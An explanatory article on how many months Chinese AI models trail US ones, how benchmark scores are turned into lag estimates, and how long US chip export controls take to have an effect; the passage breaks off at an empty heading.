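# Closing a technological lead in AI: what one policy can do and how much time a competitor has

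## What it means to lead, to lag and to catch up

A country leads in a technology when its best systems outperform those of every other country. A country trying to catch up is a follower. A country can lead in one technology and follow in another. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) places the United States ahead in AI chip design and generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), and China ahead in industrial robots and clean energy. Estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) put the American lead in AI models at three to nine months.

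"Months behind" can refer to different quantities, which can easily differ by a factor of two. We need to define the phrase before we can judge whether the follower could close a lead of that size with one decision, such as a subsidy or a change in the rules on chips, and whether the decision would take effect soon enough to matter.

### Gap, lag, catch-up time and parity

The capability gap is the difference in performance between the leader's best system and the follower's on a given date, measured in points on some scale. The lag is the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader if the leader stopped improving now. Parity means drawing level with a leader that keeps improving, which may never happen even when the lag is short.

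Suppose two programmes move along a line marked in points. The leader is at 60 and the follower at 48, so the gap is 12 points. The leader has been advancing 2 points a month, so it passed 48 six months ago, and the follower's lag is six months. The follower may take more or less time than that to catch up, depending on how fast it moves from here on.

| Follower's speed (points a month) | Gap today | Lag today | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Parity if the leader keeps moving at 2 |
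|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 6 months | 12 months | never; the gap widens |
| 2 | 12 points | 6 months | 6 months | never; the gap stays at 12 |
| 3 | 12 points | 6 months | 4 months | after 12 months |

The lag depends on how fast the leader covered the gap. If the leader had crossed those same 12 points at 4 points a month, the follower would be only three months behind, even though the gap would be the same. Because catch-up time depends on how fast the follower moves from now on, expecting a follower that is six months behind to catch up in six months assumes that it now moves exactly as fast as the leader did then, and that the leader has stopped.

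A follower often covers known ground faster than the leader did, but some of its speed comes from using the leader's work. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and algorithms. The economist Li Gan built a model around that judgment in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a follower six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's knowledge. This contribution shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to reach a halted leader. Because the model assumes the 12 months, it shows how such a figure could arise but is not independent evidence for it.

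Measurements of real models show the same split. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) looked at Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. On an index that combines many tests, Kimi K3 scored about the same as the best American models had five to six months before. To estimate the forward gap, scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line until it reached the estimated score of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, and got 11 months. That period starts at Mythos Preview's release, so fewer than eight months remained when Kimi K3 was announced. By the time Chinese models reach that score, the leader will have released something else.

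A gap given in percent is even less useful for timing. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 percent, which nobody can convert into months without knowing how fast each country is progressing.

Brookings objects to measuring a lead in months at all. It argues that two countries a few months apart are effectively tied, and that a snapshot hides the rate of progress, which matters as much. The table supports the point about rates, since its three rows share the same snapshot but lead to different outcomes. The point about being tied is weaker, because it holds only if nothing important happens during those few months.

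Parity is also easy to lose. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models.

### Some terms from AI

In AI, a model is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data and uses them to produce answers, code or images. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, uses "frontier AI" in this relative sense, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, as more capable ones are released. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the report.

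Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. A laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Gan points out that compute used for one is not available for the others. Two countries with equal numbers of chips can therefore advance at quite different speeds. Compute appeals to policymakers because officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which is hard to do with ideas.

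An open-weight model is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, alter and run it. Kimi K3 is open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer cannot recall such a model after release. Publication therefore gives others the model's capabilities permanently, but not the chips or experience that a laboratory needs to train the next model.

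Diffusion is the spread of the leader's knowledge to the follower, through papers, published models, people who change jobs, copying or theft. One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this to American models on an aggressive scale, The Korea Times reported. (Economists also use "diffusion" for the adoption of a technology across an economy, which is a separate process.)

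Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or services to certain countries, or require a licence for it. Until November 2026 the United States required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to a buyer headquartered in China anywhere in the world, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from chips abroad. A Singapore-based company, for example, supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers chips already installed if the data centre later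 starts to rent them out in this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### One measure or a package

A single policy response is one measure acting on one input, such as chips, money, people or access to knowledge. A package acts on several inputs at once.

A follower could respond with a single policy, such as pooling its chips. In AI Futures Project's scenario *Why America Wins*, China holds 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, scattered among many companies, and gathers two thirds of its share into one national project. China would own no more chips than before, but its best laboratory would have far more to work with. China's 2017 AI development plan and its later "AI Plus" initiative form a large package of actual policies that push AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research, education and government services. Kyle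 Chan told a US House of Representatives committee in written testimony that these programmes aim at useful applications across the economy rather than artificial general intelligence.

A leader can also respond, sometimes in ways that shrink its own lead. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Department of Commerce stopped presuming it would refuse applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing them case by case. This was a single measure by the leader, acting on one input, but any gain in capability would go to the follower. The 23 recommendations that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published in August 2026 are an example of a leader's package. They combine building data centres at home with talks with China on managing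 the risks of rapid progress.

The distinction matters because the inputs depend on one another. More chips do little for a country that lacks the electricity to run them or the engineers to use them. A single measure can work well if it addresses what is holding the follower back, but otherwise another shortage will still limit the follower.

### Whether a response comes in time

The window is the time the follower has to catch up before the lead does lasting harm to its position. The leader might shut the follower out of a market, for example, or gain a military advantage that later progress cannot undo. No one can observe the length of a window directly. Brookings fears that the United States will become the follower and warns that the country's window is closing quickly, but does not say when it will close.

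Against the window stands the response time, the whole time from noticing a gap to the point at which a policy changes what the follower can do. A response is sufficient if

recognition + decision + implementation + construction + learning < window.

Recognition is the time officials take to notice the gap and accept that it matters. Decision covers choosing a measure and finding the money and legal authority for it. Implementation means writing the rules or contracts, handling applications and enforcing the result. These three stages make up the policy lag. Construction is the physical work on factories, data centres and power lines. Learning is the work engineers and researchers must do before the new input yields better systems. If those systems still trail the leader's, the months spent closing the remaining gap also count as learning.

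The January chip rule shows why these terms need to be kept separate. It took effect two days after its release. But according to Mondaq, an exporter still had to apply for a licence, certify that the customer had adequate security and that American buyers would not face a shortage, and submit the product for independent testing in the United States. The chips could leave the country only after these steps, and someone still had to install them and train a model.

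Measures also differ in which stage takes longest. Pooling existing chips may require little building. Attracting foreign engineers, which Brookings recommends above all other steps, requires no building, but many of those engineers first arrive as students, and a change in their numbers takes full effect only over years and decades.

Adding the lags together overstates the total when steps overlap. Builders can clear a site while a ministry is still reading applications, and engineers can practise on rented chips while the data centre is being built. Other steps must happen in order, since inspectors can't enforce a rule before it is written. If the policy lag is 6 months, construction takes 14, and 8 months of learning pass before the first improvement, the total is 28 months without overlap. If the engineers complete 4 of their 8 months of learning during construction, the total falls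 to 24.

The leader keeps advancing while the follower waits for a policy to take effect. The two programmes on the line are 12 points apart, and both advance 2 points a month. If a policy raises the follower's speed to 3 points a month after those 24 months, the gap stays at 12 points for two years, then shrinks by a point a month until the follower draws level in month 36. If the window was 30 months, the policy failed, even though it did exactly what its designers promised. If the follower instead starts at 1 point a month, the gap grows to 36 points by month 24, and raising its speed to 3 at that point brings parity in month 60.

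Arms control has long used a test of this kind. A 1989 US government assessment, which Gan cites, distinguished three requirements, which were to gather information about Soviet cheating, judge its significance and have countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the idea to an agreed pause in AI development during which the follower secretly carries on. The leader stays ahead if it can detect the breach and restart its own work in less time than the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's illustrative numbers, that time shrinks as the follower's stock of chips grows, from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to notice a breach would be quick enough at the start but too slow a year later.

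### Why governments ask

Plans for handling advanced AI conflict sharply. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* includes a crash national project, export controls, the removal of export controls, and international coordination in its list. The choice is mainly between restricting a rival, investing at home and agreeing on limits, and each option depends on a belief about how much time is available.

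Restricting chip sales is meant to lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. The AI company Anthropic argues, in an essay on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, that America's main task is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from the policy it recommends. People who would lift the restrictions want to keep China dependent on American chips. In effect, the two camps disagree about whether selling chips today would improve Chinese models sooner than withholding them would push China to make good chips itself.

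Investment at home pays off only if the results arrive inside the window, which favours measures with little to build or learn.

When a leader wants to agree on limits, the follower's catch-up time determines how long the leader can slow down alone and keep its lead while it looks for a partner. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down alone. It thinks an agreement with China could gain years and perhaps decades, but would take longer to set up. If the true catch-up time is six months, a leader that relies on the one-year estimate and pauses for that long will fall behind before the year ends.

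## How the US lead over China in AI is measured in months

Analysts estimate how many months Chinese models trail US ones from benchmark scores and release dates. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems or software bugs to repair, with a scoring rule. If a Chinese model solves 74 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and 46 percent in another, you can't tell from those scores alone how many months it trails. Converting scores into months takes three steps, and an analyst's choices at each step can change the result considerably.

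### From scores to months

The first step puts all models on a single scale of capability. The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from psychological testing and estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation publishes evaluations of this kind, and CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

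p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ solves it half the time. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the whole table of successes and failures. The formula uses only the difference θ − δ, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction.

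The second step is to plot each model's capability against its release date. Each country's frontier consists of the models that set a national record when they came out. Some analysts draw the frontier as a staircase that rises with each record, while others fit a straight line through it.

In the third step, the analyst finds the date when the leader's frontier reached the follower's current best score. The time since that date is the lag, which is the horizontal distance between the two frontiers. The capability gap is the vertical distance between them on a single date.

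### The eight months of May 2026

CAISI applied the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. It drew the two frontiers from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

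On this scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The gap of 460 points is 2.3 times 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The factor of three is rounded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint paper by CAISI and its British counterpart, equates 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the ratio about 14.

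The individual results vary far more than the single figure suggests.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | advanced science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | moving programs to another programming language | 78% | 44% |
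| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

DeepSeek's own technical report suggests a much smaller US lead than CAISI's eight months. On the benchmarks the company chose, V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's comparison seems fairer, because it committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. Two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, use tasks that are not public, so developers could not have trained on them. The difference was 7 points on the public software benchmark and 34 on the private one, which shows how much this can matter. But private tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the largest difference is on the hacking challenges, which CAISI doesn't count among its held-out tests. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on those challenges from a subset of the tasks.

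CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably has a political agenda, and cited a private index on which the gap held steady while CAISI's chart showed it widening. A second measurement, independent of the US government, is therefore valuable.

### Epoch AI's index

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index also uses item response theory, but gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. The slope reflects how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. For each day since 2023, Epoch measures the lag as the time since the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model on that day, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven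 months and ranged from four to 14 months.

The lag reached its maximum of 14 months as much because the best American models hardly improved after GPT-4 as because Chinese developers were slow to catch up. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. But GPT-4 also topped the whole index for about a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for even a third as long. By Epoch's later scores, the best American models of May 2024 were only three or four points ahead of DeepSeek's best.

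The leader has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. A follower that stays seven points behind would therefore be 14 months behind at the old pace and six months behind at the new one.

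Epoch AI made a separate estimate for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones. It found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the frontier. These two numbers seem inconsistent at first, because at 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12). Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

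Most of the difference comes from a lenient rule. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90 percent interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and 7 points convert to exactly six months. On this evidence, six or seven months is the better estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier.

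Epoch, a private institute, uses a different set of tests from CAISI and also finds DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 about equal, scoring them at 149.2 and 150. But CAISI's figure may mislead as a measure of the whole country's lag. Four days before V4 Pro, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151 on Epoch's index. That places it between American models from October and November 2025, five to six and a half months earlier. The two Chinese models' scores have overlapping error margins, yet the national lag changes by two months or more depending on which one is counted as China's best.

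### How 3 percent and several months can both be right

Other widely reported figures make the lead sound negligible. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead at 3 percent in October, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* in The Straits Times. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* observes that the belief that China is catching up has persisted even though the ECI has consistently shown otherwise.

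Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce ratings like those of chess players. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and China's Dola-Seed 2.0 had 1,464. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage lead is meaningless. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model, the lead would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 percent, even though the models' answers would be the same. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That advantage is small, but it concerns the questions that people happen to type into a website, and two models can both handle most of those well.

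Bloomberg's figure comes from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Because scores can't exceed 100, strong models end up close together. With CAISI's 460-point gap, for example, the stronger model solves 99.6 percent of tasks that the weaker model solves 95 percent of the time, and 40 percent of tasks that the weaker model solves 5 percent of the time. The difference in capability is the same in both cases, so a benchmark made up mostly of easy tasks will show the models as nearly equal.

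CAISI's earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from December 2025, found a gap that varied widely by test. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam that every recent model passes easily, the Chinese model scored 89.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

Even a fair percentage can be converted into months only if we know how fast scores are rising. Suppose the American record on LiveBench rises by half a point a month. The 2.3 points between the two models would then equal a lag of nearly five months, so "3 percent behind" and "five months behind" would describe the same gap. Bloomberg's analyst also compared only the best model from each side, and just three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

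### Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth

Rankings mislead in a different way, because one new release with a few variants can push a model down several places while the gap hardly changes. Kimi K3 slid down the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, between July and September 2026. Just after its launch, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked higher, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Kimi K3 had not become worse, and the places it lost don't translate into months, because the scores near the top were so close. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed Kimi K3 at 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.

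Kimi K3's third place had overstated its standing from the start. scaling01 converted its Artificial Analysis score into a lag of about 1.5 months by comparing it with neighbouring models, and 2.9 months by using a trend line. On the ECI, the comparison with neighbouring models gave 4.4 to 5.3 months. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights of its tests by hand, and 58 percent of the weight was then on Kimi K3's strengths, coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

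The contrast was greatest in hacking. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of writing attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the best models gained full control of the target about 20 times and Kimi K3 never did. The institutes caution that their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 rests on that one benchmark, so its error margin is wide. Still, a policymaker who cares about cyberattacks would have learned little from the third place.

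Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in late October, and 60 percent of the weight now rests on private questions or hidden answers, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version. The gap was 12 points on the new one, even counting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not out yet. By late November, Tom's Hardware found Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 18 points. About nine of the 15 points of apparent growth came from the new test and about six from new models.

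LiveBench and the rebuilt index also show very different gaps for nearly the same system. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 3 percent behind on LiveBench in September. Its October version scored 32 on the rebuilt index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis seems to accept that an index it keeps rebuilding can't track a lag over the years. Alongside the rebuilt index, it launched a separate Progress Index, modelled on Epoch's, to compare models of different ages.

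### The estimates of late November

In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing an Epoch report that it said found a six-to-seven-month gap in "intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Epoch's own page makes a narrower claim. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranks models on a version of the index that covers only hacking and computer security. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that version, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This result covers one field, so it doesn't establish a general lag. The nine-month figure has even weaker support, because Tom's Hardware gives it only as a projection of what would follow if American companies succeed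 in curbing distillation.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, published on 1 December, gives a better figure for general capability at this date. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. This lag is close to Epoch's average since 2023 and near the top of the range of four to seven months that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in the summer. The institute's estimate for most of 2025 had been six to ten months, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported the newer estimate as a sign of rapid catching up. Together, the measurements show that the lag has fluctuated between roughly four and eight months for about two years, and none shows it closing for good.

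### What pushes the figures up or down

Part of that movement comes from the timing of releases. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model on Epoch's list was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6 points. American models had passed that score on 11 December 2025, so the lag was about seven months. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, at 157.3 points, a level that American models had passed on 5 March. The lag fell to 4.4 months overnight. It then grew by a day each day, and would have passed six months by mid-September if no other Chinese model had overtaken Kimi K3. Measurements taken just before and just after a Chinese release can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the trend. Fitting lines through each country's best scores over time avoids this problem but hides real breaks in the trend. That method put Kimi K3 6.1 months behind.

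Public benchmarks tend to make the lag look too short. Epoch warns that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. Moonshot's launch material for Kimi K3 listed 35, with 24 for images or agentic work and none for hacking, biology or long documents.

A fixed set of benchmarks also becomes less informative as models improve. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 points against 95.5. But three months earlier OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which called for new benchmarks and reopened the gap. Anyone using only the old benchmarks would have concluded that the gap had closed.

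Unreleased models also hide part of the lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month to the true lag. But Chinese developers hold models back too, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks. The effect on the lag depends on which side holds models back longer, which outsiders don't know.

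For a business that buys answers on a budget, China may be only slightly behind, or not behind at all. Most comparisons let each model use as much computing effort as it can. On the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 gains 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while the cost rises from about $1 to $10 a task. At the lowest setting it would score about 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

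A lag in months can understate the US lead because it doesn't account for scale. A benchmark tests one copy of a model, but a country's use of AI also depends on how many copies it can run and how fast. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Even if the two countries had equally good models, the amount of work those models do could differ greatly.

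### A lag is not a forecast

All these figures describe results already on record. Forecasts of when the follower will reach today's frontier are much less certain. Chinese models would take 11 months to reach Mythos Preview, according to scaling01's calculation, with a 90 percent range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Extending only Moonshot's trend gave 8.6 months, and extending only Z.ai's gave 8.8. The target is also uncertain, because Mythos Preview has no official ECI score and estimates range from 158 to 166. At 14 points a year, that range equals about seven months of progress.

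A lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in points grows. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which pointed to about 168. If Chinese models now stand where American ones stood six and a half months ago, their score is about 162, the American record in mid-May. The gap is then around 12 points, compared with 8 for open-weight models in the first five months of the year. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates its scores as new results come in and 80,000 Hours may have used a different scale. At the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 measured for Moonshot, closing a 12-point gap would take ten to eleven months, even if the leader released nothing more.

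## How long a policy takes to have an effect

In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman divided the delay in economic policy into three parts: the time until officials recognise a need to act, the time until they act, and the time until the action changes the economy. Other economists later named the first two the inside lag, because they occur within government, and the third the outside lag. A central bank can raise interest rates within weeks of noticing inflation, but firms and households may take more than a year to change their spending. A legislature may take a year to pass a tax cut, which may then raise take-home pay within a month.

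For technology policy, the inside lag (the policy lag) also covers implementation, and the outside lag includes construction and learning. US export controls on AI chips show how long each stage takes, because the government has changed them repeatedly since 2022 and published most of the changes, with dates, in its official journal.

### Putting a decision into force

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that writes the chip rules, can usually put a decision into force within days or weeks.

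| Measure | Announced | In force | Days between | Reported effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 0 to 14 | They bought slower chips that Nvidia designed for China |
| Ban on those slower chips | 17 October 2023 | 23 October (Nvidia's main chips) to 17 November 2023 | 6 to 31 | DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025, partly for other reasons |
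| Controls on fast memory and more equipment | 2 December 2024 | 2 to 31 December 2024 | 0 to 29 | By January 2026, forecasts of Huawei's output assumed a memory shortage |
| Licences for Nvidia's H20 | April 2025 | April 2025 | same month | Sales stopped until the US reversed course in August |
| Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 | 8 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 38 | Small deliveries by August 2026 |
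| Licences for data centres that rent to Chinese firms | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026; 17 February 2027 for some existing services | 3 to 93 | Developers expected delays by 26 November 2026 |

US law exempts export controls from the usual public consultation and waiting period, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes for the H200 rule. The bureau also keeps the notice short on purpose. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it told companies that wanted more time to prepare that a six-month delay to the 2022 rules would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

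Nvidia's behaviour in 2023 suggests that the worry was justified. The revised rules gave companies a month's notice, and Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia, with $5 billion of orders at stake, tried to use the month to deliver orders meant for 2024. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the ban already applied to its main data-centre chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). When the government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had so little warning that it was left with unsold stock. It took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

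A long notice period also carries a political risk, because a new government can drop a rule before companies have to comply. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, came out on 13 January 2025, a week before a change of president. Companies had 122 days to comply. The new administration announced before the deadline that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

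### Noticing the problem and deciding what to do

The stages before a rule comes out take much longer. The 2022 ban applied to chips above certain performance thresholds, so Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that Reuters (2023) described as complying with the rules. The revision that covered them came 375 days after the original ban. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time officials spent recognising the problem and how much deciding what to do about it.

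The rule on rented computing power shows the split more clearly. The bureau had long advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. By May 2025 it was warning companies that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese firms could support military uses. The House of Representatives passed a bill on remote access in January 2026, but the rule did not come until November, 18 months after the warning.

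Officials had therefore recognised the problem well before they acted. WilmerHale describes a split between government agencies over whether to issue the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote or directed it. The bureau had also backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China, attributes the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before. If Doshi is right, the timing depended on an event that officials could not have scheduled.

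### Why a ban on sales acts slowly

A ban on sales stops new chips from arriving, but the follower keeps every chip it already has. Suppose it owns 100,000 chips and has been buying 10,000 a month. After three months of a ban, it has 100,000 chips instead of 130,000, or 23 percent fewer. After a year, it has 100,000 instead of 220,000, or 55 percent fewer. The follower also falls further behind as the leader grows. US computing power has historically tripled each year, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. If that continued, the computing power of a follower with a fixed stock of chips would fall by two thirds relative to the leader's in a year.

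DeepSeek's best-known models show how long installed chips can hide the effect of a ban. The company trained V3 and R1 on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, 14 and 15 months after the United States banned sales of that chip. The main effect of the 2023 ban may still have been to come when those two models made it look like a failure.

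Observers had expected DeepSeek to release its R2 model in May 2025. The delay became public in August, 22 months after the H800 ban. The model was late because training on Huawei's Ascend chips failed, even though Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. The export ban was only part of the cause, because Chinese officials had also urged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

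The December 2024 controls also affected AI developers indirectly, by restricting high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI chips with data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave exporters until the end of that month to comply. A memory shortage reaches developers only after chipmakers have used up their stocks and produced fewer chips. CNAS cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would make just 300,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 because it would run out of this memory.

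By contrast, the follower loses rented chips when the rental ends. If it rents 30,000 of its 100,000 chips abroad and the provider cuts it off, it loses 30 percent of its chips that day. The November 2026 rule could therefore slow some developers much sooner than the earlier bans did.

Permission to buy chips can also work quickly if the chips exist or a factory is already making them. The buyer only has to get them through customs, install them and train a model. Subsidies for new factories, such as those under the US CHIPS Act, can't increase the supply of chips until the factories are built.

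### Permission to sell the H200

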